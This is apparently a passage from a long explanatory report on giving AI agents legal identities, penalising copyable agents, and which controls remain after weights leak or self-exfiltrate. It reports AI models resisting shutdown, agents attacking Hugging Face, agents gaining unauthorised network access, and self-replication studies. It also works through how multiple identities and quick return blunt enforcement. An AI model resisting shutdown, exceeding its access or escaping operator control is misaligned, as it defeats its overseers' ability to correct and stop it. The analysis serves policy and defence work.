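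The bill would also recognise decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), which follow programmed rules and often keep their records on a blockchain. MDZ's *Empresas sin dueños humanos* says that these could operate without human members, but The Next Web's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026) says that they would still need some people. A human representative would sign where the law requires a person's signature, and a human promoter would have unlimited liability for the company's obligations when it was formed. Companies subject to anti-money-laundering rules would also need a human compliance officer.

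The historian Yuval Noah Harari objected that removing the accountable human would create the kind of gap that company law is meant to prevent. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI business, wrote that AI agents deserve no more legal standing than a laptop. Milei replied that a legal category would make AI-run businesses easier to regulate, because officials would have a named company to deal with.

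Some of Argentina's senators also worried about liability. Under the original text, an automated company must use its own assets to pay for harm its agents cause, and the bill has no other provision on who pays. El Cronista's *El proyecto de Sturzenegger que Bullrich busca destrabar* reports that the government's negotiators agreed in August to require that identifiable humans be responsible. Ricardo Nissen, a former head of the agency that supervises companies in Buenos Aires, told senators that the bill's main purpose was to free business owners from all liability. According to La Nación's *El oficialismo saca del congelador el proyecto de ley de sociedades*, the head of the financial intelligence unit supported the bill because he expected it to give his unit direct access to information about companies. The bill was still in a Senate committee in August.

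| Type of company | Who is behind it | Who pays for harm | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LLC that an agent runs | At least one human or company | The LLC, and sometimes its member or the agent's operator | Legal now |
| Bayern's memberless LLC | Nobody | The LLC | Disputed |
| Delaware AIC | One member | The AIC, and the member in some cases | Draft, expected in the legislature in January 2027 |
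| Argentine automated company | Identifiable humans, under the August changes | The company, and perhaps those humans | In a Senate committee in August 2026 |

### States that deny AI personhood

Idaho passed a law in 2022 that denies personhood to AI, animals, natural features and objects. Utah passed a similar law in 2024. By late 2026, at least four states had explicit bans on AI personhood, according to *The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026).

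A bill in Ohio would go further and bar AI systems from owning property and from serving as a company's manager, director or officer. Ohio had not passed it by late May 2026, Rentier Digital reports, and it lapses at the end of the year unless the legislature acts. In September Adrielle Camuel, a state representative in Kentucky, proposed a bill that would confirm that AI is not a person and stop people from using AI to shield themselves from criminal liability (James, 2026, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*). Kentucky's legislature next meets in January 2027.

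Laws like Idaho's don't clearly prevent an AI agent from running an LLC, because the LLC is the legal person and the agent claims no rights of its own. Ohio's ban on AI managers addresses this more directly. The ban would be hard to enforce against a human manager who approves whatever the agent suggests, but that human would still be responsible for the decisions.

### Would a company make the agent easier to control?

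Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez argue that a legal identity creates a "defined target to which responsibility and damages can attach". They expect a ban to fail, because AI-run businesses would move abroad or use anonymous infrastructure beyond the reach of any court.

Erik Hoel, a neuroscientist, and Anthony Aguirre, a physicist at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, think that giving AI almost any legal rights would start a slide towards disempowering humans. They oppose giving AI either the personhood that humans have by nature or the practical kind that companies have. They want humans to control AI systems, with registration and readable decisions so that nobody can hide behind an AI in court. An earlier opinion article, *It's game over for people if AI gains legal personhood* (2025), warned that AI systems might accumulate property and contracts until they became an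 economic force of their own.

Both sides want a registered name and a record of what the agent did. They disagree about whether an AI-managed company should be able to bear liability for harm in place of the people who set it up.

Whether a separate company for the agent helps the people it injures depends on who would otherwise pay. Suppose a firm worth $50 million runs an agent that causes $3 million of damage. If a court holds the firm responsible, the firm can pay the full amount. If the agent works through a separate company with $500,000, the victims may get only a sixth of what they are owed, unless they can make the parent contribute. They would be better off with the separate company only if the firm were bankrupt or impossible to find, and a firm that wants to stay hidden is unlikely to apply for a supervised trial.

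Identification would improve the most. An AIC's name would have to show that it was an artificial intelligence company. The company would also have to tell business partners who its member was and keep an office in Delaware to accept court papers. These rules would help a supplier find out whom to sue, but they would not show which copies of a model were making the decisions or expose an agent that used an ordinary LLC.

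Having its own company would make an agent more dependent in some ways and less in others. The agent would have assets that a court could freeze and contracts that it would lose if the company were dissolved. But an agent with its own income could rent processors without asking its operator for money, so the operator could no longer stop it by withholding funds, which is one of the simplest ways to do so. This danger is greater if the agent runs on its own copy of the weights than if it uses a hosted model.

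Substitutes would be easier to find if several jurisdictions offered this kind of company. An agent's backers could choose the place with the lowest capital requirement, and each government would have some reason to keep its rules attractive. LoPucki's warning about competition between states seems strongest here, because Delaware and Argentina are openly competing for this business.

The state would gain a clear power to dissolve the company, but might hesitate to use it. *The Ethics and Challenges of Legal Personhood for AI* describes personhood as a lever that humans have used to give and take away legal rights. But the authorities did not revoke HSBC's charter, and an AI-run company that thousands of people relied on could be just as difficult to close. The liability shield could also make the member less willing to watch the agent closely, because the member would have less of its own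 money at risk.

Dissolving the company would do little to stop the agent from returning quickly, because the model would remain intact. Delaware's requirement that the member be able to terminate the agent is much more useful. But a state could impose the same requirement on anyone who operates a powerful agent, without letting the agent manage a company.

The safeguards in Delaware's draft come mostly from the member, who has to supply the money and be able to switch the agent off. A court could enter a judgment against a company with no members, but there would be nobody to supply the money or switch the agent off. A state that mainly wants victims to be paid could require the operators of risky agents to carry insurance, as most states do for drivers. The operators would remain liable, and the agents would not need to own anything.

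## Why might penalties aimed at one legal identity miss an agent that can be copied?

A penalty on one company or account can miss an AI agent because copies of the agent may be working under other names. If a court closes Marlow Trading, the invented heater importer, a human director with no other company may need months to start another. An AI agent that ran Marlow could already be running five other importers and open a sixth the next morning. Safeguards like those in Delaware's draft apply to one company at a time, so they work only if someone can tell which companies the same agent runs.

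### What would the law punish?

Suppose Marlow's agent forges a safety certificate. The penalty could apply to the instance that forged it, but that instance may have run for twenty minutes and stopped months before the hearing. It could apply to the model's weights, but millions of other customers may use the same weights without forging anything. The agent's memory and written instructions probably explain more about the forgery, but they are a small file that anyone with access can copy or edit. If several agents worked together, the penalty might have to apply to all of them.

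Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, illustrate the problem with an invented story set in 2030. A householder lets an AI agent speed up her internet connection. The agent makes seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and deploys a cluster of small open-weight models. Three months later the FBI comes to her door because her network has been using a defence contractor's network. The small models no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the agent that approved the route. Arbel and colleagues ask how many AI actors the story involves, and no answer is obviously right.

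The real attack on Hugging Face, which about 700 agents joined, raised the same question of how many culprits there were. OpenAI could stop the whole test without answering it, but a court that wanted to punish only the guilty agents would have had to answer it.

Arbel and colleagues infer from 2025 experiments by Palisade Research that at least some AI models give weight to the survival of their copies. OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. Models that already resisted shutdown did so more when the instructions said that the machine held their only copy. This limited evidence is suggestive at best, because the wording of the instructions clearly mattered. For example, o3 also resisted less when the instruction referred to shutting down "the machine" rather than "yourself".

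Anthropic has promised to preserve its models' weights, partly because some models try to avoid shutdown. The promise will change an agent's behaviour only if the agent's goals depend on those weights surviving, rather than on a particular memory or task.

*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) proposes setting aside the question of what an AI really is. It treats personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that societies can divide up as they need, for example to create an "individual" that a court can sanction. That seems sensible, but creating such an individual is useful only if penalising it changes what the agent does.

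### Thin and thick identification

Arbel and colleagues distinguish two tasks, including "thin" identification, which ties an AI's act to a human principal (the person or firm the AI acts for). It resembles a bank's know-your-customer (KYC) checks, and a court needs it before considering whether anyone was careless. Even honest users have some reason to keep the connection vague, because they risk being sued for what their agents do.

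"Thick" identification picks out a lasting AI agent with coherent goals of its own, so that the penalty falls on whatever made the decision. Arbel and colleagues think the law will need this too, and compare an AI agent to a Walmart employee who commits murder. Walmart should pay if its managers ordered the killing or could easily have prevented it, but the law also punishes the employee, who could have chosen not to kill. Similarly, an AI agent's owner may take every reasonable precaution and still not foresee what the agent will do.

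Identical twins, Anna and Betty, illustrate the difficulty. If Betty doesn't care about Anna and the authorities always punish Anna, nothing deters Betty. If each twin is happy as long as either of them succeeds, punishing one achieves nothing, and the innocent twin may even confess to protect the other. The law would have to treat the twins as two agents if they were indifferent to each other, but as a single agent if they were devoted to each other.

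All this assumes that a penalty can change what an AI does. Arbel and colleagues say penalties can work on an agent that feels no fear, as long as it pursues goals and adjusts when an action would set those goals back. In their online simulation, language models change their choices as the legal penalties change, which shows that models can take account of a penalty when someone tells them about it. An agent in the middle of a long task would also have to find out about the penalty and expect somebody to enforce it.

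### How an A-corp would work

Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of company called an algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, which humans own and AIs run. If Marlow's director used one to buy her stock, it would work like this:

1. She registers the A-corp and discloses that she owns it. If she sells it later, the sale takes effect only once it is on the public record.
2. The government issues the A-corp a secure digital key, as the same three authors explain in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents*. She gives the key to an AI manager.
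3. The manager issues tokens with limited powers to other agents. One agent may only read price lists, while another may spend up to $100.
4. A supplier checks the token against a public registry before accepting an order. This takes milliseconds, and an order above the limit fails in the way a card payment does.
5. Anything an agent does with a valid token counts as the A-corp's own act. The A-corp can't argue that the agent exceeded its instructions.
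6. If the heaters burn down someone's kitchen, the householder sues the A-corp, and a court can take its money and computing power.

The director would have the same limited liability as the owner of an ordinary company.

The named owner provides thin identification, while thick identification is supposed to emerge from the A-corp's property. An agent needs money and compute to achieve anything, so the agent with the key has a strong reason to share full control only with agents that have the same goals. For example, one copy of a model might have instructions to book a flight to Istanbul and another to book one to Copenhagen. If the Istanbul copy gives the other unlimited spending power, the money may go on a ticket to Copenhagen. It would do better to give the Copenhagen copy a limited task, such as comparing taxi prices. A-corps that share control carelessly will run out of money and close,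 so the survivors should mostly be ones whose agents work towards the same ends, without anyone outside having to count the agents.

This cleverly avoids the philosophical puzzle, but it takes time, and a badly run A-corp could injure many people before it runs out of money. It also works best if each group of agents with shared goals has only one A-corp, because two would be like the devoted twins. Arbel and colleagues doubt that AIs would set up A-corps in large numbers, because each would need registration and capital, and they note that AT&T has not created millions of subsidiaries to deal with its customers. They also promise to answer the objection that criminals would switch identities, but the three objections they then discuss don't include it.

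### When losing one copy costs little

Deterrence depends on how much the agent or its owner would lose. If ten copies of an agent each run a fraudulent online shop and earn $10,000 a month for the same person, permanently closing one shop cuts the group's income by a tenth. But if a replacement opens the next day, the group loses only about $330 in sales and whatever was in the closed shop's account. The fraud is still profitable, so an agent that weighs gains against losses would continue.

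An agent is easier to deter if it wants to achieve something itself, because another copy's success is then no substitute. Arbel and colleagues compare such an agent to a person who wants to climb Kilimanjaro and isn't satisfied when a friend does it. But it is hard to tell from outside whether an agent has this kind of goal, and two copies can behave the same way while pursuing different goals.

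The human owner's motives are easier to guess than the agent's. Running many copies gives her little protection if the authorities can find her and either imprison her or take the earnings from all ten shops.

### When another copy takes over

How much a penalty incapacitates an offender depends on how quickly the offender can return, as these invented figures show. A fraudulent firm operates for 30 days before the authorities revoke its registration, and then needs 90 days to return under another name. It is active for 30 days in every 120, or 25 per cent of the time. An AI agent also lasts 30 days but needs only one day to return, so it is active for 30 days in every 31, or about 97 per cent of the time.

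Extra identities make such penalties even less effective. If the agent has three identities, each out of action for one day in 31, and the authorities discover each one independently, the chance that all three are out of action at the same moment is (1/31)³, or about 0.003 per cent.

| Invented case | Share of time with every identity shut down |
|---|---|
| Firm with one identity | 75% |
| Firm with three independent identities | 42% |
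| Agent with one identity | 3.2% |
| Agent with three independent identities | 0.003%, or about 18 minutes a year |
| Agent with three identities that the authorities always revoke together | 3.2%, or about 12 days a year |

The 0.003 per cent figure depends almost entirely on the three identities being revoked independently of one another. If all three use the same bank account, a single discovery can expose all of them, and the agent is no better off than with one identity. Even if the authorities revoked all three together only once every 300 days on average, the agent would be completely shut down about 0.3 per cent of the time, roughly 100 times as much as with independent identities.

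Even if the authorities revoke all the identities together, the agent is still active 97 per cent of the time, because it returns so quickly. To reduce that share, they have to use the shared trait to recognise the replacements as well. If they found every new set of identities after one day instead of 30, the agent would be active half the time, and if they found each set after an hour, about 4 per cent of the time.

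### When the money is spread thin

Long before AI, owners were splitting up businesses to limit what victims could recover. Arbel and colleagues cite *Walkovszky v. Carlton*, a New York case in which a man injured by a taxi sued the company that owned it, which had only two cabs and the minimum insurance. Carlton had allegedly divided his taxi business among ten such companies. In 1966 the state's highest court held that this alone did not make him personally liable.

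Software would make it much cheaper to divide a business among many companies. In a November 2026 paper whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026), Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank argues that AI companies would cost almost nothing to create, so minimum capital rules would become ineffective. Suppose the law requires each company to hold $20,000, and an owner has an AI-run business with $2 million in assets. As a single company, the business could pay a $1 million claim in full. If the owner divides it among 100 companies with $20,000 each, they all obey the rule, but a victim with the same claim against one of them can collect only 2 per cent of it.

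Zucca seems more likely than Arbel and colleagues to be right about this. AT&T wants customers to recognise its name, so it would gain little from splitting into millions of pieces. A business whose victims are mostly strangers, like a taxi firm, would gain much more. Registration costs would discourage splitting only if they were large compared with the claims the owner avoids.

Zucca's other main concern is that many AI companies would run on the same model, so one defect could make all of them cause harm at once. Hadfield and Koh also expect copied agents to make correlated mistakes that do not average out. If 1,000 companies each have a 1 per cent chance per year of causing $1 million of damage, and the accidents are independent, there will be about ten a year, and an insurer can cover them by charging each company a little over $10,000. If the accidents all come from one shared defect,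 most years will have none, but there is a 1 per cent chance each year of $1 billion in claims. The average cost is the same, but an insurer that has collected $10 million can't pay $1 billion.

Only the developer is well placed to prevent a defect in the model, yet Zucca says current rules make it bear a small fraction of the harm. He compares the developer to a lender that sells packaged loans to investors and so has less reason to check the borrowers. Regulators make such lenders keep at least 5 per cent of the risk. Zucca calculates that an AI developer would need to bear nearly all the losses that the companies using its model cannot pay. If outsiders can't observe how much safety work the developer does, it would need to bear the full harm its defects cause.

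He also warns against simply copying insurance regulation, which requires companies to hold enough capital to stay solvent with 99.5 per cent probability. A company can meet this standard while ignoring a disaster it expects once in a thousand years, so the rule gives it almost no incentive to prevent one.

Zucca would add together the liabilities of all companies under common control and make developers hold capital to pay for defects in their models. In the example of the 100 companies, the victim could claim against the whole $2 million. A court would still have to find out who controls the companies, and shell companies can hide this. Making the developer pay avoids this problem, but someone else may have modified the model, and Hadfield and Koh point out that few legal systems hold people liable for harm they could not foresee or prevent.

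### Controls on what the copies share

The calculation with three identities is a reason to look for something all the copies share. If they all use the same hosted model, its developer can disable them all. But innocent customers then lose the model too, as they did with Fable 5 in June. Disabling the model is reasonable if the model itself is dangerous, but far too broad a response to one dishonest customer.

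A court can also put pressure on the developer without acting against the model. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes proposals to hold developers responsible for defective design, or to make them give up profits earned unjustly at others' expense, though it notes that courts have no established doctrine for failures of autonomous agents. One may develop soon. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026), California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over several alleged cyberattacks, including the one on Hugging Face. The state alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards. It can name OpenAI as the defendant without showing which of the 700 agents did what.

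If the copies also share weights, a government could publish a digital fingerprint of a banned model's file and tell hosting companies to refuse any file that matches. But changing even one number in the file changes an ordinary fingerprint, and cloud providers usually can't see which model a customer is running.

Shared hosting is easier to use as a means of control. If three companies rent servers through one cloud account, the provider can suspend all three at once. An agent can avoid this by spreading its copies across several providers, but it then has to pass each provider's identity checks and keep more accounts funded.

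Copies with the same weights and instructions tend to behave alike. They may write similar emails, contact suppliers in the same order or move money in the same pattern. Investigators can use these similarities to link accounts that have nothing else in common, much as token transfers helped to link Grinex to Garantex. But lawful copies of a popular model may also write very similar emails, and a dishonest operator can change the instructions in minutes. Matching behaviour is therefore probably a better reason to investigate an account than to close it automatically.

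A verified human sponsor may be the most useful link between copies for enforcement. Each agent could open accounts only under the name of a person who had proved their identity, and if the authorities caught one agent, they could suspend all the others with the same sponsor. The agents' owner could get around this by paying strangers to lend their names. At the pace assumed in the calculation, an agent would need about 12 sponsors a year to maintain one identity, or about 35 to maintain three. A profitable fraud could afford that, but the police could question each recruit.

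### Would only honest operators register?

In 2024, Alan Chan and colleagues proposed giving identifiers to individual instances of AI agents, so that anyone dealing with an agent could look up information about it. Arbel and colleagues think this kind of scheme could solve thin identification but not thick identification, because it would not show which instances share a goal.

Hadfield and Koh suggest that every agent that makes contracts could be registered to a legally accountable person. They ask whether an agent that broke a contract by accident should stay on a blacklist forever, and warn that agents might erase or falsify their records. Copying makes blacklisting harder still. If a new copy starts with a clean record, making one is an easy way to escape a bad record. For the copy to inherit the old record, whoever runs the registry has to know where the copy came from.

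Blycha and colleagues propose registering agents as legal objects attached to identified people or companies, and checking each agent's actions against the relevant law as it acts. They write that existing technical systems can confirm that an agent exists and has permission to use a service, but not who is legally responsible for it. They want organisations to admit only registered agents.

Arbel and colleagues accept that a voluntary registration scheme would fail. Criminals have little reason to register, a pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car never had a chance to check its credentials, and some businesses would rather not know whom they are dealing with. They would therefore require agents to register and businesses to check them, with penalties for those that don't. In their summary for CLS Blue Sky Blog, they criticise Argentina's plan to put "Automatizada" in company names as "a label,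 not a leash", because it would not help a victim find out which company's agents caused the harm.

Requiring businesses to check for registration addresses much of the objection that criminals won't register. A criminal who never registers still needs someone to rent him servers or accept his payments, and that business may refuse because it is honest or afraid of a fine. Arbel and colleagues also hope that control over access to American markets and compute would discourage operators from moving to countries with weak rules.

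But Arbel and colleagues say that people acting for themselves would face no new checks. This leaves a large gap, because an unregistered agent could pretend to be a human customer. A website would then have to find a reliable way to tell agents from humans or ask every customer for identification, and ordinary people would lose some privacy. Arbel and colleagues also mention a lighter version that would cover only high-risk fields such as finance and healthcare. That looks like a better place to start, because a bank already has to identify its customers, and an agent pretending to be human would still need a human's passport.

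## If a model's weights were copied out, which controls would remain?

Once an outsider has a copy of a model's weights, the developer can no longer switch that copy off, watch what it does or ban the people who use it. Whoever runs the copy still needs hardware, electricity and usually money, so a cloud provider, a landlord or the police could stop it if they knew about it. These controls are fairly strong when the model needs an expensive server but weak when it runs on a gaming computer.

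### Four situations

| Situation | Who can run the model | Controls lost | Controls that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| People steal the weights | The thieves and anyone they share the file with | The developer's off switch, monitoring and account bans | Arrest, sanctions, cloud accounts, chip sales |
| An AI copies out its own weights | The AI, wherever it can get hardware | The same, and there may be no human operator to punish | Identity checks, and the owner of the hardware |
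| The developer publishes the weights | Anyone with suitable hardware | The same, for every user and for good | Action against each user or host separately |
| An agent runs elsewhere but uses a hosted model | Only the developer or its contracted provider | Control over the agent's program and memory | Closing the account or withdrawing the model |

People have already leaked important models. In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and about a week later someone put the weights on a file-sharing network. In January 2024 the French developer Mistral said that an employee of one of its early customers had leaked an older model. The American research organisation RAND (2024) cites both cases in its report on securing model weights and treats such leaks as irreversible. Mistral's file carried a watermark, which could help identify the leaker but not recover the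 copies.

The remaining controls depend heavily on who the thief is. A criminal gang may need a cloud account, and its members can go to prison. A government can run the model in its own data centres, which leaves other governments with little except limits on the chips it can buy in future. The developer may not know about the theft, because a skilled attacker can copy the weights without changing the original file, according to the trade publication SecurityWeek.

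If an AI copied out its own weights (self-exfiltration), it would have no company or bank account in its own name. It would have to borrow someone's identity, find a human helper or break into other people's machines. A provider can refuse a customer whose identity looks false, and the owner of a hijacked machine can unplug it, but each must first notice that something is wrong.

An AI acting against its developer's wishes may not need to leave the developer's machines. According to the podcast host Robert Wiblin, METR concluded in May 2026 that models had the means, motive and opportunity to run small unauthorised deployments inside AI companies. The developer would keep all its controls over such a deployment, because it owns or rents all the machines. The difficulty would be noticing it, as it was for OpenAI in July.

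An agent can also move without taking any weights, because its program, instructions and memory may fill only a few megabytes. In a comment on *Personality self-replicators*, a LessWrong post about such agents, one reader expects them to multiply very quickly because making each copy takes so few resources. But every copy still needs an account to use the model, and the developer can close that account. These agents are therefore the easiest to copy but also among the easiest to stop, as long as the developer recognises their accounts and they can't manage with an open-weight model instead.

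### Copying is cheap, running is not

A model's weights are numbers called parameters. Developers often store each parameter in 16 bits, but users can compress it to 4 bits with only some loss of quality. A model with a trillion parameters would then take up 4 trillion bits, or 0.5 terabytes, and fit on a drive the size of a phone.

A model normally runs at a useful speed only if its weights are in the fast memory attached to the chips. A server with eight Nvidia B200 chips has about 1.44 terabytes of this memory and costs several hundred thousand dollars. Rental prices vary widely between providers, so the table uses assumed hourly rates of $4 for each B200 and $0.50 for a high-end gaming card.

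| | Trillion-parameter model | 30-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Size at 4 bits per parameter | 500 gigabytes | 15 gigabytes |
| Time to copy at 1 gigabit a second | 67 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Suitable hardware | One eight-chip server | One high-end gaming card |
| Electricity at full load | About 14 kilowatts | Under 1 kilowatt |
| Rent for a year | About $280,000 | About $4,400 |

Some hosted models are probably bigger still. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* that some of the leading ones are believed to have more than 5 trillion parameters. At 4 bits each, 5 trillion parameters would fill 2.5 terabytes and need at least two of the servers.

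Each running instance also needs memory for the text it is processing. After loading the trillion-parameter model, the server has about 940 gigabytes left. If every instance uses 9 gigabytes, the server can hold roughly 100, at about $2,800 a year each. A group of 1,200 agents, the size of OpenAI's test in July, would need 12 servers and cost about $3.4 million a year.

That is a lot of money for a small criminal group, but a short attack would cost much less. Running the same 12 servers for two and a half days, about as long as OpenAI's agents were inside Hugging Face's systems, would cost roughly $23,000. Cost therefore limits how long a large group of agents can keep running much more than what they can do in a weekend. An agent could also earn its own rent, since $2,800 a year is well below what a successful fraud or an ordinary freelance job brings in.

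Payments would remain a control because the provider has to be paid, and each payment can reveal who is behind the account. The hardware would be another, because somebody owns the building it is in. One of these servers uses as much electricity as about a dozen American homes, not counting cooling, so a company would probably notice if someone were secretly running several in its office. If a tenth of the chips fail each year, a group with 12 servers of its own will lose nine or ten chips a year, and an AI would need a person to replace them. None of these needs guarantees that anyone will shut the agents down, but each makes them depend on people who could.

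Running a 30-billion-parameter model requires the cooperation of far fewer people. The model fits on hardware that millions of households already own, so no cloud provider has to approve the user. It uses about as much electricity as a small heater, which would not look unusual to an electricity company. However, it is much less capable than a larger model.

An attacker could use other people's hardware instead of paying for it. Centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus* reports Anthropic's estimate that a network of hijacked consumer devices as large as Kimwolf, which infected more than 2 million, could hold about 133,000 copies of a small model. Their combined output would be no more than that of about 40 Nvidia H100 chips. Renting five ordinary servers would provide the same output, but the provider could switch them off in minutes, while nobody could switch off all 2 million hijacked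 devices at once.

### Keeping the weights in

Nobody can reliably retrieve copied weights, so most of the effort has to go into preventing the copying. RAND defines five security levels, each meant to stop a more capable kind of attacker than the last.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Opportunistic professional | One security specialist, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
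| SL3 | Crime syndicate or insider | Ten specialists, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state agency, ordinary operation | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | Most capable states, top-priority operation | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion |

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to obtain a model's weights, from guessing passwords to bribing staff. They judged eight of these probably beyond anyone less capable than a leading state agency. Their estimates are for a single operation, and repeated attempts are more likely to succeed, just as a suspect customer is more likely to get an account by applying to twenty banks than to one. But a single successful theft is enough to lose the weights, whereas closing a fraudster's bank account is worthwhile even if he opens another next month.

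Larger models are harder to steal because their weights take longer to copy. In May 2025 Anthropic said it had begun limiting how fast data could leave the systems that hold its weights. At a hypothetical limit of one megabyte a second, copying a 500-gigabyte model would take almost six days, which would give the security team time to notice. Copying a 15-gigabyte model would take about four hours. RAND notes that most staff don't need to read the complete weights, so a company can let them use the model without giving them a way to copy it. But the developer can't keep a hosted model on a computer with no network, because customers need to connect to it.

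Developers seldom say which of RAND's security levels they meet, and a speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, says this information is not public. Anthropic came closer than most in May 2025, when it said its new protections were meant to stop criminal groups and most other attackers, but not the most capable states or sophisticated insiders. That roughly matches SL3 without the harder insider cases. Work on the top level, SL5, was still at an early stage in 2026, when the first version of *SL5 Standard for AI Security* appeared.

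RAND designed its levels with human attackers in mind. *Securing AI from exfiltration* lists an AI copying itself out as a separate danger from theft by a state. The AI would in some ways resemble an insider, because developers already let their models write code and work on internal systems. In July, OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to part of the company's network without anyone granting it. Limits on who can read the weights and how fast data can leave should work against an AI as well as a person, provided the AI doesn't help enforce them.

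Good security for weights does much less to protect the knowledge of how to make them. That knowledge is easier to steal than the weights because, as RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) explains, someone can pass on a useful technique in a short conversation. It is less immediately useful, though, because a rival who learns it still has to train a model, which is much more expensive than running a stolen one. RAND's 2024 report cites an estimate of $78 million for training GPT-4.

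### Could an AI spread by itself?

METR concluded in its 2024 threat model that authorities would probably find it impractical to shut down hidden groups of rogue agents, but it gave low priority to a special test for this danger, according to PulseAugur's *METR researchers warn rogue AI agents could multiply and acquire resources*. In *RepliBench*, a 2025 study for the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues found that leading models did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication. The models completed many of the component tasks but struggled with identity checks. AISI warned that even a model that passed every component task might fail to replicate itself.

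Palisade Research later reported that models had copied themselves between computers with deliberately planted weaknesses. Euronews (2026) called this the first known demonstration of its kind. In October, Anthropic's *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) concluded that small models might be only months away from being able to copy themselves without a data centre.

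Zhou and Freeman acknowledge that their tests were simplified and that copies would probably spread slowly, taking days to double in number. Even slow spread could become serious, because a group that doubles every three days grows about a thousandfold in a month if nobody stops it. Eventually, however, it would run short of suitable machines.

Their most complete result is weaker than it sounds, because no model small enough for cheap hardware could finish the whole sequence reliably. The only open-weight model that finished it was GLM-5.2, which has 744 billion parameters. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* explains that GLM-5.2 ran on a separate server throughout and installed a much smaller model on the test machines. Cybersecurity experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,'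 study finds* had raised a similar objection to earlier research, saying that moving and running a very large model takes a lot of resources and would probably attract attention.

Ciaran Martin, who used to run Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told reporters that the post was an "interesting technical paper with more than a hint of vendor exaggeration" (Geo News, 2026). Nolan reports that Gregory Kurtzer, chief executive of the software company CIQ, complained that Anthropic had designed the experiment to succeed and that the results still did not support the headline. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the warning, which is mostly about open-weight models, because it sells hosted ones.

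Other specialists took the warning more seriously. Zhengxiong Li of the University of Colorado Denver told Geo News that an AI able to spread without a central service might be hard to contain. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, thought it reasonable to consider the possibility but cautioned against treating it as a prediction.

Michael Bailey, a Georgia Tech professor who has studied self-spreading software since the early 2000s, expects to see self-replicating models but disputes Anthropic's use of the term. In Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, he says the experiments did not show a program making full copies of itself and running them, as a traditional computer worm does. He expects AI mainly to make familiar attacks cheaper by automating work people now do by hand. If he is right, the usual defences should still help, but against more attackers.

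Anthropic projected that small models would match GLM-5.2 on this task by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate. The evidence so far doesn't support this. In late October the experts who spoke to Engadget still described self-replicating models as a future development, and one of them, Chris Canal of the testing company EquiStamp, said he would have expected to start worrying in the summer of 2027. The projection could still come true, but even a small model that matched GLM-5.2 in a simplified test might fail on real machines with working security. The critics are right that Anthropic has not demonstrated an emergency, but the difference between this winter and next summer is fairly small for anyone planning a defence.

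### Weights that nobody can recall

A developer that publishes a model can remove the file from its own website, but it can't delete the copies other people have downloaded. RAND says securing particular copies no longer has any value at that point. The developer also can't rely on safeguards built into the model. Canal says EquiStamp's work with FAR.AI found that publicly known ways of removing them generally work, and that nobody has a robust alternative.

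How much this matters depends on the gap between open-weight and hosted models. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in late 2025 that the best open-weight models were about three months behind the best hosted ones on average. In early 2026, the International AI Safety Report put the gap at less than a year. Both figures are rather old for such a fast-changing field. They also compare only models available outside the companies, so they may understate the lead of unreleased ones, such as the research model that attacked Hugging Face.

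If open-weight models trail hosted ones by three to twelve months, a government that restricts a hosted model because of a dangerous skill probably has about that long before an open-weight model has the same skill. The Commerce Department could make Anthropic withdraw Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in a day with a letter, but a similar one to the publisher of an open-weight model would affect only future downloads from the publisher's own site.

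Cloud providers would keep some control for a while, because the first open-weight model to match a leading hosted one is likely to be large. GLM-5.2, for example, needs about 370 gigabytes at 4 bits per parameter, so most people who want to run it at full speed have to rent a server. Providers can close the accounts of customers they catch misusing it.

This stage lasts until a small model catches up. Hugging Face was already using GLM-5.2 in July 2026, so Anthropic's projection implies that small models trail it by around half a year on this one skill. Suppose a hosted model learns to break into hospital networks in January, a large open-weight model can do the same in July, and a small one follows the next January. Until July, the hosted model's developer can withdraw the skill from everyone. For the next six months, cloud providers can refuse many of the people who want to misuse it.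 After that, anyone with a good gaming computer can run the small model, and the hospitals' main protection will be the repairs they made to their networks during the year.

Open-weight models also have benefits. Hugging Face used one, GLM-5.2, to investigate the July attack against it. A ban on publishing weights would have removed that option, but OpenAI's agents would still have had a hosted model with its safeguards turned off.

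The best time to control an open-weight model is before its developer publishes it. Training a leading model still takes thousands of chips, a lot of money and a company that the authorities can identify. RAND recommends basing the decision to publish on whether the model's risks justify controlling access to it, and a government could require developers to test for those risks first. But no single government can impose such a rule on every developer. American officials can restrict the supply of chips to Z.ai, the Chinese company behind GLM-5.2, but they can't order it to keep its next model private.

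## How well have authorities stopped software that has many copies or no owner?

Authorities have often cut criminals off from software running on other people's computers, but they have rarely got rid of every copy. The nearest precedent for copied AI model weights is the botnet, a large number of hijacked computers controlled together. Authorities take down a botnet by seizing or blocking the servers or internet addresses that its operators use to send orders. This can stop most of the harm long before anyone cleans the infected computers. It works much less well against software that nobody directs, such as the cryptocurrency service Tornado Cash, or files that people want to keep, such as the leaked weights of Meta's LLaMA model.

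### Gameover Zeus and Emotet

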